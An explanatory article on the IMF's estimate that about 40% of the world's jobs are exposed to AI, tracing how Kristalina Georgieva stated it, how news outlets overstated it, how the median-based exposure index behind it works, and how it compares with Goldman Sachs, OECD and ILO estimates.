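# How Kristalina Georgieva's figure of 40% of jobs exposed to AI was reported, criticized and tested

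## What did Georgieva say about 40% of jobs, and how was it reported?

The claim that about 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organization of 191 countries that monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial difficulty. Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist and the IMF's managing director since 2019, made the figure public on 14 January 2024, the day before the World Economic Forum opened its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. She has repeated it since, usually with a figure of about 60% for advanced economies, and was still using both in October 2026.

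Journalists have presented the 40% as the share of jobs that AI will affect, disrupt, hit or cut. The underlying estimate covers only the share of workers whose occupations require abilities that AI could also supply. It includes many occupations in which AI would mostly help the worker.

### The blog post and the study behind it

In a post on the IMF's blog, *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, Georgieva (2024) wrote that "almost 40 percent of global employment is exposed to AI." She put the share at about 60% in advanced economies, where roughly half of the exposed jobs might gain from AI through higher productivity. In the other half, AI might take over key tasks, which could lower demand for labor and so reduce wages and hiring. Some of those jobs might disappear, but only "in the most extreme cases." The rest of the post dealt mainly with inequality,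 which she expected AI to worsen in most scenarios, and with the safety nets and retraining she said governments should provide.

Georgieva took the number from a study by eight economists, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, which the IMF issued as a "staff discussion note," a format it uses to invite comment and debate. A disclaimer at the front tells readers not to attribute the authors' views to the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. Georgieva heads that management, so her use of the figure gave it more authority in public than its publication in a discussion note did. Some reporters treated her as an author of the study. Euronews' *Almost 40% of jobs around the world will be impacted by AI* (2024) quoted a passage from her blog post as something she "writes in the report," and Confino (2024), in *AI will hit the labor market like a ‘tsunami,’ IMF chief warns*,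 a story for Fortune, described the January report as "authored by Georgieva."

### What "exposed" means

Cazzaniga and colleagues define exposure as the overlap between what AI applications can do and the human abilities an occupation requires. They call an occupation highly exposed when it scores above the median on an index of that overlap. A high score does not indicate whether the worker will gain or lose, so the authors add a second measure, complementarity. It estimates how much an occupation's social and physical setting and skill requirements protect it from replacement. AI is more likely to assist workers in occupations with high complementarity.

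Judges show how the two measures combine. They are highly exposed because AI has become good at analyzing text, but society is unlikely to let an unsupervised machine hand down rulings, so the authors expect AI to make judges more productive. Clerical workers are also highly exposed and have much less of this protection. Telemarketers are the authors' prime example of workers whose tasks AI is likely to take over. Dishwashers have little exposure to AI.

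Applied to employment data from 142 countries, the two measures give this breakdown of all jobs:

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The authors use the phrase "at risk of displacement" only for the low-complementarity group, which makes up 33% of jobs in advanced economies, a little over half of the 60% that Georgieva quotes. They add that workers in the other group can also lose out if they lack the skills to use AI or their employers fail to invest in it. The authors don't estimate how likely displacement is or when it would happen. Their calculation assumes that the mix of jobs and tasks stays as it is today, and they say the pace of AI adoption is difficult to foresee.

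The half-and-half split fits rich countries better than poor ones. Low-complementarity occupations make up 55% of exposed jobs in advanced economies, 60% in emerging markets and nearly 70% in low-income countries. Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs, but a larger share of them are vulnerable. Georgieva's post applied "roughly half" to the advanced economies, but several news reports applied it to all exposed jobs worldwide.

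### The coverage in January 2024

Most of the first stories appeared on 15 January. The human-resources trade site HCAMag kept a form of the original verb in its headline, *AI to expose nearly 40% of jobs worldwide*, but even that headline turned a description of existing jobs into a future event.

A larger group of headlines used "affect" or "impact" instead. They include Xinhua's *IMF chief says AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide* (2024), DW's *AI set to impact 60% of jobs in developed economies* (2024), and the headlines on the Euronews story and on a report by the news agency AFP that the Turkish broadcaster TRT World carried. These verbs are vague, but they leave open whether the effect is good or bad.

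Other headlines used more negative verbs. The BBC's story, *AI to hit 40% of jobs and worsen inequality, IMF says* (Liang, 2024), which Radio New Zealand republished, used "hit", as did The Independent's *AI will hit 40% of jobs and worsen inequality, IMF warns*. CNN's headline began with *‘Jobs may disappear’* and then said that AI could disrupt nearly 40% of global employment. This put Georgieva's most extreme case in front of a number that covers all the cases, including the favorable ones.

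Outright claims of replacement came from smaller sites. TechRound, a British startup publication, said in its headline that AI "will cut" up to 40% of jobs. TechCentral.ie's *IMF says 40% of jobs will be impacted by AI* (2024) had a moderate headline, but it opened by saying that some of the jobs would disappear and others "will find replacements in AI," which implies that no one in an exposed job would benefit.

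Headlines were often harsher than the sentences beneath them. The BBC, CNN and The Independent all used the verb "affect" in their opening sentences. The split between jobs that may benefit and jobs that may suffer came later, second in DW's story and eighth in CNN's. The table also includes a longer AFP interview with Georgieva that the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah ran.

| Outlet | Wording of the opening sentence | Paragraph where the split first appears |
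|---|---|---|
| DW | "could affect" | 2nd |
| TRT World (AFP) | "will impact" | 4th |
| Daily Sabah (AFP) | "poses risks to job security" | 5th |
| Liang (BBC) | "set to affect" | 5th |
| Euronews | "will impact" | 5th |
| CNN | "could be affected" | 8th |
| Xinhua | "will affect" | Absent |

The delay mattered most at Euronews, where the second paragraph said Georgieva had warned that AI could end up "leaving millions out of work." Her post contains no estimate of job losses. Xinhua's omission also spread, because other outlets republish the Chinese agency's stories. The Ghana News Agency (GNA) reproduced the story with the same omission in *IMF chief says AI will affect almost 40 per cent of jobs*. Both versions quoted Georgieva on AI's promise for productivity and growth, but left out that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit.

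### Georgieva's own wording, 2024 to 2026

The IMF itself used the word "affect," so reporters did not introduce it. The IMF's summary line above Georgieva's post read "AI will affect almost 40 percent of jobs around the world," and added that it would replace some and complement others. Four days later, the caption to an explanatory video, the IMF's *What is AI?* (2024), repeated the claim without that qualification. In the full text of the post, which the news agency IPS reprinted as *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024), Georgieva also switched terms, describing global employment as "exposed" in one paragraph and jobs in advanced economies as "impacted" in the next.

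Speaking to AFP that weekend, she also dropped the "may" she had used in writing, saying that advanced economies "are going to see 60 percent of their jobs impacted," as quoted by TRT World. She still gave equal attention to both outcomes: a job might disappear altogether, or AI might enhance it and raise the worker's income.

Four months later, at an event in Zurich on 13 May 2024, Georgieva said that AI was hitting the labor market "like a tsunami," an image that was then repeated around the world with the 40% figure. Revill's Reuters report, *Artificial intelligence hitting labour forces like a “tsunami”*, also paraphrased her as saying that AI was likely to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% worldwide "in the next two years." Georgieva's January post gives no such deadline, and taken literally this one ran out in May 2026. Because the sentence is a paraphrase, it is hard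 to know whether the deadline was Georgieva's or the reporter's. Either way, it turned a claim about today's occupations into a prediction that events could prove wrong.

In Zurich, Georgieva used the tsunami metaphor but also said AI could bring a "tremendous increase in productivity if we manage it well," and Reuters quoted both remarks. The metaphor, which suggests only harm, was more memorable, and editors used it in headlines such as TechRadar's *IMF boss warns AI "tsunami" could devastate global jobs market*.

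At Davos on 23 January 2026, Georgieva said the IMF expected AI to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies over the next years, "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed," and 40% globally. "This is like a tsunami hitting the labor market," she added, according to *Kristalina Georgieva*, Enoch's report for the Nigerian broadcaster Arise. In 2024 she had told readers that about half of exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit and that disappearance was the extreme case. At Davos she still named the favorable outcome first, but she gave no indication that any of the three outcomes was more likely than another. In a calmer interview with the World Economic Forum at the same meeting, she said that the data so far did not bear out the fear of shrinking employment.

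Georgieva listed three outcomes for the affected jobs (enhanced, transformed or eliminated) without giving proportions, which made the list easy to shorten. Business Today's *AI 'tsunami' will leave young workers & middle class at risk* (2026) kept all three. Arise also quoted all three, but under a headline about AI "threatening" 60% of jobs in advanced economies. The clearest omission was in Fortune's *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer* (Bove, 2026), published the day after the speech. Bove left out "enhanced" and wrote that AI could "transform or eliminate" 40% of the world's jobs and 60% of those in advanced economies.

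"Transform" arguably covers enhancement, and the article later quotes Georgieva's remark that AI already enhances one job in ten. But the sentence containing the 60% figure now mentioned only upheaval or loss, and the headline said the productivity gains would "wipe out jobs." A note at the end discloses that Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor checked the facts, but nothing in the article shows whether the tool played any part in the word's omission. A day earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported more carefully that AI might raise earnings for some workers while hurting others, especially the young.

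By October 2026, when the IMF and the World Bank held their annual meetings in Bangkok, Georgieva had qualified her tsunami comparison. "It is a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless," she said on 12 October, in a remark that accompanies The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). TechRadar had attributed the phrase "slow-moving tsunami" to her in its account of the Zurich speech, but the Reuters report of that event does not contain it. Her list of outcomes also changed. *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (Fore, 2026), another Fortune story, gave the IMF's estimate as 40% of jobs "augmented, downgraded, or eliminated." A Ukrainian report based on Reuters copy lists the same three outcomes and adds that they may happen over time, so the list is probably close to what she said.

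InternetUA's headline, *ШІ-бум може призвести до ліквідації або переформатування 40% робочих місць у світі* (2026), repeated the mistake Fortune made in January. It translates as a warning that the AI boom may eliminate or reshape 40% of the world's jobs, and it leaves out the jobs AI would augment. Geo News' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026) compressed the speech further, describing the tsunami itself as "expected to affect 40% of jobs" in a summary line.

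Georgieva and the press both removed nuance, at different stages. The IMF began the shift from "exposed" to "affect", and Georgieva replaced the half-and-half split with a list without proportions and supplied the metaphor. Newsrooms moved the split down the page or cut it, used stronger verbs in headlines, and dropped the favorable item when they shortened her list. The newsrooms' changes did more damage once Georgieva had dropped the split, because by 2026 her speeches no longer included proportions that a careful reporter could restore.

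Some reporting errors did not come from Georgieva's phrasing. On 13 October 2026 the Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust published a story that the news distributor allAfrica carried as *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026). The story's first sentence gives the global figure as about 40%, and a later sentence correctly applies the 60% to advanced economies. The headline combines the 60% with the word "global" from a different sentence, which overstates the claim by half.

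The body of that story also gives 23% for low-income countries, while the figure in the 2024 note is 26%. According to the story, Georgieva attributed the lower figure to slower adoption of AI in poorer countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues instead attribute it to fewer people there working in the kinds of jobs that AI could assist or replace, and their measure does not include the speed of adoption. Georgieva may have misspoken, used a newer estimate or been misheard.

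Her written wording changed much less. Three days after the Bangkok speech, Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, another post on the IMF's blog, that "roughly 40 percent of jobs globally are exposed to AI," and that exposure rises to about 60% in advanced economies. Apart from "roughly" in place of "almost," this is nearly the sentence she published in January 2024.

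## How was the 40% calculated, and what do economists object to?

To reach the 40%, the IMF economists took an existing score for how closely each occupation overlaps with AI and counted the workers in occupations that scored above the median occupation. The most serious objection is to this cutoff, because the score only ranks occupations against one another and so can't be used to determine where exposure begins.

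### The score

The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, links ten applications of AI to 52 human abilities. The abilities come from O*NET, the US government's database of what American occupations involve, and range from inductive reasoning to stamina. *Workers’ Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) lists the applications: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, visual question answering, image generation, reading comprehension, language modeling, translation, speech recognition and instrument recognition in recorded music.

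A crowd of online raters supplied the links, scoring how related each application is to each ability. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, the IMF working paper behind the method of the 2024 note, give the example of oral comprehension, which has a score of 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten scores is its exposure, A. An occupation's AIOE is then the average exposure of the 52 abilities, weighted by how prevalent each ability is in the occupation (L) and how important it is there (I). For occupation i and abilities j:

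AIOEᵢ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lᵢⱼ × Iᵢⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ × Iᵢⱼ)

For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, memorization has an exposure of 0.84 and dynamic strength, the ability to exert muscle force repeatedly, has 0.27. An imaginary job that puts four-fifths of the weight on memorization and one-fifth on strength would score about 0.73. With the weights reversed, it would score about 0.38. These scores mean only that the first job overlaps with AI more than the second, not that AI could do 73% of one and 38% of the other.

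### The cutoff and the count

The cutoff for high exposure is the median AIOE score. Cazzaniga and colleagues never say directly, even in Annex 2 of their note, which details the measures, whether this is the median occupation or the median worker. Annex 3, on workers who change jobs, refers to an "occupation code with exposure above the median," which suggests they used occupations. So does the working paper, where Pizzinelli and colleagues rank occupation titles, counting each once however many people hold it. The 40% figure also fits this reading, because a cutoff at the world's median worker would have classed about half of all workers as exposed.

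For the worldwide figure, the economists matched the scores to employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), using 72 broad occupational groups, by their count. They then averaged the results across countries, weighting each country by its working-age population. The text of the note gives the number of countries as 142, but an annex table lists only 125 for the chart of country groups. The exposed share varies widely between countries, from about 46% to 78% among advanced economies and from about 4% to 46% among low-income countries.

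The complementarity index was used only to divide the 40% into groups, not to calculate it. Pizzinelli and colleagues built the index from the education and training a job requires and 11 of the 57 "work contexts" in O*NET, such as public speaking, responsibility for other people's health and the consequences of errors. They grouped these into six components and took the simple average. Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest value, 0.31, and oral surgeons the highest, 0.78.

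The economists acknowledge that they chose the 11 contexts by their own judgment, though leaving out any one component made little difference to their results. They also expect the index to become outdated. If people come to trust AI with medical diagnoses, for example, a doctor's responsibilities will offer less protection. Some occupations are already hard to classify. The working paper puts surgeons in the low-exposure group, while the 2024 note gives them as an example of high exposure and high complementarity.

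### What the median does to the answer

Suppose an economy has only six occupations:

| Occupation | AIOE score | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 30% |
| B | 0.30 | 20% |
| C | 0.45 | 10% |
| D | 0.55 | 15% |
| E | 0.70 | 15% |
| F | 0.90 | 10% |

The median score is 0.5, halfway between the scores of C and D. Occupations D, E and F score above it and employ 40% of workers, so 40% of jobs count as exposed. The scores alone give no reason to prefer this cutoff to 0.6 or 0.4. A cutoff of 0.6 would count only E and F, or 25% of jobs, while 0.4 would count C, D, E and F, or 50%.

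If AI improves and every score rises by 0.1, the median rises to 0.6, the same three occupations lie above it, and the exposed share is still 40%. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the share would have risen to 50%, because C would have crossed the cutoff. When the median is recalculated, the share can change only if workers move between occupations or if AI advances so unevenly that the ranking of occupations changes.

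Half of all occupations would be "highly exposed" whether AI could do very little or almost everything, so such a figure cannot measure general progress in AI. Georgieva gave almost the same number in October 2026 as in January 2024, but this doesn't show that AI's reach stayed the same in between.

### The warning in the IMF's own working paper

The most damaging criticism of the 40% figure came from some of the economists who later published it. In October 2023, three months before the figure appeared, Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that AIOE describes which occupations are more exposed than others but is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the absolute number of exposed workers. They added that it would not yet be prudent to attempt an absolute figure, given the uncertainty and the speed of developments in AI. All five later signed the 2024 note that published the 40% figure.

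In the 2024 note, Cazzaniga and colleagues concede that both the indicators and the median cutoffs are relative, but they defend the categories because they bring out "the overarching differences across occupations." This is a reasonable defense of comparisons between occupations and countries. Wherever the cutoff is set, clerical work overlaps with AI's abilities more than dishwashing does, and a larger share of workers is exposed in a country where most people work in offices than in one where most people farm.

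The defense doesn't justify the 40% figure itself. Elsewhere the note describes low-exposure occupations as having "minimal or no potential for AI application," but a ranking can't show how much potential an occupation has in absolute terms. A careful statement of the finding would be that about 40% of the world's workers are in the more exposed half of occupations. This is much less striking and leaves open how exposed those occupations are.

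### Do the same jobs involve the same tasks everywhere?

O*NET describes American jobs, so the IMF calculation assumes that an accountant in Kenya does the same work as one in Ohio. Cazzaniga and colleagues list this among their caveats. Pizzinelli and colleagues had argued that it was unlikely to spoil comparisons between countries, partly because the international job classification already captures some of the differences. It counts a worker in a factory with few machines, for example, as a laborer rather than a machine operator.

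Lewandowski and colleagues tested the assumption with surveys from 53 countries that asked workers what they do, including how often they use spreadsheets, read professional journals or do heavy physical work. They used the American answers to match survey questions to O*NET abilities. The resulting scores correlated at 0.91 with the original AIOE across broad US occupations, so the surveys seem to measure much the same thing. They then applied the method to the other countries.

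Average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the US level when jobs were assumed to involve the same tasks as in the US, and 0.8 below when each country's own tasks were used. Differences between people in the same occupation explained 78% of the variation across countries. Differences in the mix of occupations, the only kind the IMF method can detect, explained far less. The gaps were widest among managers, professionals and technicians, and computer use at work was the largest single reason for them. The argument about laborers and machine operators does little to explain these gaps, because managers, professionals and technicians have the same job titles in rich and poor countries.

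Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the 2024 note overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries. Many of their surveys date from 2011 to 2018, and those in the poorer countries mostly covered only cities, so the size of the overestimate today is uncertain. They also measure exposure in relative terms and offer no replacement for the 40%. But it is fairly clear that the note's estimates for these countries were too high, which affects the global figure more than the 60% for advanced economies because most of the world's workers live in poorer countries.

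### How far do exposure indices agree?

One argument for AIOE is that it agrees with its best-known alternative, which uses a very different method. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, rated the tasks in O*NET by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time they take without loss of quality. AIOE instead links AI applications such as video games and translation to human abilities. Lewandowski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the two indices across broad occupational groups in the United States.

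Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, found much less agreement among scores from eight sources. On average, one score accounted for only 11% of the variation in another, and some pairs were negatively correlated. They then tested the scores against monthly records of unemployment benefit recipients in each US state from 2010 to 2020, grouped by last occupation. The best single score explained 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk, and all the scores together explained 29.1%. Adding the scores to a model that already included education, skills, region and season raised the share of variation explained by 18 percentage points. *AI Exposure Scores*, a review of this literature by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), gives nearly identical results for the version of the study published in 2025.

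The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of indices. The 2023 comparison included measures of routine work, computer use, exposure to robots and the share of workers with a degree. The index most similar to AIOE was an earlier one from 2018. There is no reason to expect a measure of robot exposure to match a measure of language skills. The level of detail probably matters too, since averaging over broad groups hides differences between indices on individual occupations.

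The 0.95 correlation could also arise because the two indices share a weakness. According to *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, a 2026 working paper, AIOE and the Eloundou index both largely capture how much thinking a job involves. An index based on the wording of AI patents has almost no correlation with either of them (0.03 and −0.03).

A high correlation supports the ranking but doesn't make the cutoff any less arbitrary. In the six-occupation economy, a second index could rank A to F in the same order and still give 25% or 50%. The unemployment results are also limited because the data end before ChatGPT was released. They are a good reason not to read a single exposure score as a forecast of job losses, but weaker evidence about how well such scores will predict the effects of newer AI.

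### When AI models do the rating

Many newer indices follow Eloundou and colleagues in asking an AI model to rate the tasks. For *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same instructions and tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. When the researchers used the ratings to estimate AI's effect on employment in US counties, the result went from a statistically significant loss to an insignificant gain depending on which model rated the tasks.

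Yin wrote in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%. For example, Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rates them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Lund and colleagues note that the models' ratings differ most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

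Even a single model's ratings can be inconsistent. When Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20% of the ratings changed (*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*).

This makes it harder to replace the IMF's 40% with a better figure, because the obvious alternatives depend on which model does the rating. It does not directly undermine the 40% itself, since people supplied the ratings behind AIOE.

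A further problem would remain even if every model agreed. In November 2026 Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. Some tasks go faster with a general-purpose AI system alone. Others would go faster only with something more, such as new software, a connection to the employer's internal data or the ability to interpret images. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks of the latter kind half credit. Mouchel and colleagues varied the credit and counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5:

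| Credit for tasks that need something more | Eloundou ratings | Ratings by Mouchel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The same Eloundou ratings therefore put the exposed share of US employment at roughly 4% to 57%, depending on how much credit is given. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much unrealized potential should count as exposure today. They recommend that anyone who publishes an exposure figure also report the results for other amounts of credit. The IMF's use of the median as its cutoff is a similar choice, but the 2024 note gives no results for other cutoffs.

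Estimates based on what people actually use AI for also depend on researchers' choices, because the users of any one service are not typical of all workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the usage data in an analysis of employment, and the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Between one company's consumer and business services, the effect changed sign.

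### Could the figure be too low?

Most of these objections suggest that the 40% is too high or too precise, but it may also understate AI's reach. AIOE dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and two of its ten applications are kinds of game. Pizzinelli and colleagues say that it covers "narrow" AI, which finds patterns and makes predictions. They count text and image generators as narrow AI, but not software that can think and act autonomously. None of the ten applications describes carrying out multi-step work with a browser and office programs, which current AI agents can do.

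Because the cutoff is the median, leaving out new abilities does not automatically make the 40% too low. The omission affects the ranking if agents have advanced faster in some occupations than in others, as seems likely for work done entirely on a computer, but many of those occupations are probably above the median already. The omission matters more if the 40% is read as the share of jobs in which AI could be useful, because a fixed standard might now give a higher number.

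The ratings by Mouchel and colleagues give some idea of the change, although they apply to the Eloundou method and not to AIOE. Under instructions written for the AI agents of 2026, the seven models gave tasks an average exposure of 0.465, a third above the 0.348 in the 2023 ratings. When the models also received news reports, research abstracts and details of the workplace, and had to identify which part of each task takes the most time, the average fell to 0.311. This was below the 2023 average almost entirely because the models rated fewer tasks as exposed through additional software or image recognition. Six of the seven models still rated more tasks as ones AI can speed up on its own than the 2023 ratings did. The models and the instructions both changed, so the increase doesn't measure progress in AI alone, but a cutoff at the median would not show this kind of change.

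## Why do Goldman Sachs, the OECD and the ILO give different numbers?

Published estimates range from about 3% of jobs to well over half, mainly because they count jobs at different steps between exposure to AI and job loss. First, AI must be able to do some of a job's tasks, and then most of them. Using it must also cost less than paying a person, and the employer must adopt it. Even then, the job can survive if AI makes the work so much cheaper that customers buy a lot more of it. The IMF's 40% belongs at the very start of this sequence because it comes only from a ranking of occupations.

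### AI could do some of the tasks

In March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI, which produces text and images, could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They judged 13 of the 39 types of work activity in the O*NET database to be open to automation, and assumed AI could do tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-point difficulty scale. From this they calculated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could take over. They assumed AI could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or through physical labor.

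Goldman Sachs estimated that about two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI, and that in most of these AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work. Exposed tasks made up a quarter of all US work, including 46% of the work in office and administrative support but 6% in construction. The worldwide share was lower, at 18%, partly because the economists assumed that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies.

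Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million is the amount of work AI could do, expressed in full-time jobs, rather than the number of workers affected. If AI can do a quarter of the work of each of four clerks, Goldman's method counts one full-time job. The IMF's method counts all four clerks or none, depending on where their occupation ranks in exposure to AI.

Hatzius and colleagues also estimated the US share for weaker and stronger AI, including AI combined with robots, and got a range of 15% to 35%. In January 2026, two Goldman economists, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, still put the share of US work hours that AI could automate at 25% (Fortune, 2026). AI had improved greatly in the meantime, but the 2023 estimate already assumed that it would become as capable as promised.

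The ILO, the United Nations agency for labor, counts workers rather than hours. It rates how far generative AI could automate each task in an occupation. In 2023 its researchers used these ratings to distinguish automation from augmentation, in which AI helps a worker who stays in the job. According to Pizzinelli and colleagues, an occupation had automation potential if its tasks had a high average score and the scores varied little. It had augmentation potential if the average was low but the scores varied widely, so that AI could do some of the tasks but not others.

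The ILO refined the method in 2025 and applied it to 436 occupations. According to a summary of the ILO's *Generative AI and Jobs*, one in four workers worldwide has some exposure. The share ranges from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones. The ILO stressed that these figures reflect potential exposure, not actual job losses.

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, similarly estimated that about a quarter of workers in its member countries were exposed to generative AI. It counted workers as exposed if the technology could at least halve the time needed for 20% or more of their tasks. A lower cutoff gives a much higher number. Eloundou and colleagues found that 80% of jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, according to The Argument, an online magazine.

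### AI could do most of the tasks

Estimates of how many jobs are exposed shrink quickly when the cutoff for exposure rises. Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the weighted tasks. Only 7% of US employment was in such jobs. Another 63% was in jobs with an exposure of 10% to 49%, where they thought AI was more likely to assist workers than replace them, and 30% was in jobs with almost no exposure. In the ILO's 2025 index, only about 3% of the world's workers are in the highest exposure category.

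The OECD's best-known figure is harder to compare because it covers all automation technologies, not just AI. In 2023 the OECD reported that occupations at the highest risk of automation made up about 27% of employment in its member countries, based on 2019 employment. According to the South China Morning Post, an occupation counted as high-risk if it used more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities that experts considered easy to automate. An occupation could therefore qualify even if most of the job was not easy to automate.

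Which workers appear most affected depends on which technologies a study considers. The OECD found the highest risk of automation in low- and middle-skilled jobs, including construction, farming, fishing and forestry, and the lowest in high-skilled jobs. But *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023), a chapter of the same OECD report, used the AIOE approach and listed managers, chief executives and engineers among the occupations most exposed to AI. A farm laborer can therefore be at high risk of automation but have little exposure to AI.

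### Using AI pays

Most of these estimates leave out cost. The European Training Foundation (ETF), a European Union agency, warned in a 2026 review that theoretical measures often overestimate displacement because they focus on what is technically feasible rather than what is economically viable or politically acceptable.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between the share of jobs exposed to AI and the share where automation would be profitable. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared about a week after Georgieva's post and dealt with computer vision, AI that interprets images. It compared the wages an employer would save on a visual task with the cost of a system good enough to do it. About 36% of US jobs had at least one task exposed to computer vision, but automating such a task would save the employer money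 in only about 8% of jobs.

An imaginary shop shows why the gap is so wide. Its four employees each earn $40,000 a year and spend 5% of their time inspecting goods, so a system that did all the inspecting would save at most $8,000 a year. If the system cost $100,000 a year to run, the shop would leave the inspecting to its employees. A chain of 100 such shops could save $800,000 a year with the same system, so automation would be worth the cost.

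The 8% is a historical result for one technology at the costs of that time. It is a limited guide to today's language models, which a business can often rent by subscription instead of building its own system. Cost still matters for these models, and so does access to information. In *How will AI impact the labor market*, a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026, Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, gave the example of a doctor's office. AI might handle parts of checking in, but it needs access to private records once a patient wants medical advice.

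### The employer adopts it

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about a quarter of US businesses were using AI by December 2026. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) quotes a survey that put the share at 9.3%, but that survey covered only generative AI used in production during the previous two weeks. Neither figure measures how much work AI does in those businesses. Thompson expects businesses to adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities grow, and large companies to automate before small ones.

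Goldman's displacement estimates are for when AI adoption is complete. In August 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated that AI would displace 6% to 7% of US workers, or 3% to 14% under other assumptions. They expected full adoption to raise productivity by about 15%. By June 2026 Briggs had raised the displacement estimate to about 9%, or 15 million workers over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman kept 9% as an upper figure in an October note and added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%.

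Briggs's estimate rose from 6% to 9% because he changed his method. He kept the 15% productivity assumption. The new method is based on the flow of workers out of existing jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. The Miami Herald reported that it relies on a historical pattern in which each 1% gain in productivity from technology raised the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over two years.

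Adoption may also come well before the layoffs. In the October note, Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 but held steady while the economy grew. If AI follows this pattern, a calm labor market during an expansion is weak evidence of how many jobs will eventually be lost.

### Demand grows too little to make up for the labor saved

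Suppose an agency's 100 translators produce 1,000 pages a day, and AI halves the labor needed for each page. The agency then needs 50 translators for the same output. If lower prices raise orders to 1,500 pages, it needs 75 translators, and employment falls by a quarter. If orders rise to 3,000 pages, it needs 150 translators, and employment rises by half, even though the translators' exposure to AI is the same in both cases.

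Employment here is output multiplied by the labor needed per page, so output has to double for every job to survive. Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If wages are the agency's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price halves. With a constant elasticity:

new employment ÷ old employment = ½ × 2^ε

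Employment falls if ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The two outcomes above correspond to elasticities of about 0.58 and 1.58. If wages make up only half of the agency's costs, the price drops by a quarter, and ε has to be about 2.4 for output to double. If the agency also keeps part of the saving as profit, ε has to be even higher.

In the March 2026 essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that exposure alone is a poor guide to a worker's prospects. Even fully automating a task can lead to more hiring and higher wages in an occupation, or to layoffs. Imas says the outcome depends partly on the elasticity of demand and on the number of tasks in a job. A worker with many tasks still has plenty to do after AI takes over one of them, while a worker with only a few may not.

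Imas thinks people should worry much more about trucking and warehousing. Hatzius and colleagues had rated only 11% of the work in transportation and material moving as exposed, so a low exposure score may be less reassuring than it seems.

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Thompson gives the examples of taxi drivers and proofreaders. Satellite navigation replaced the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the routes. Many more people could then do the job, and wages fell. Spell-checkers replaced the least expert part of proofreading, which left work that fewer people could do, and those who could do it earned more.

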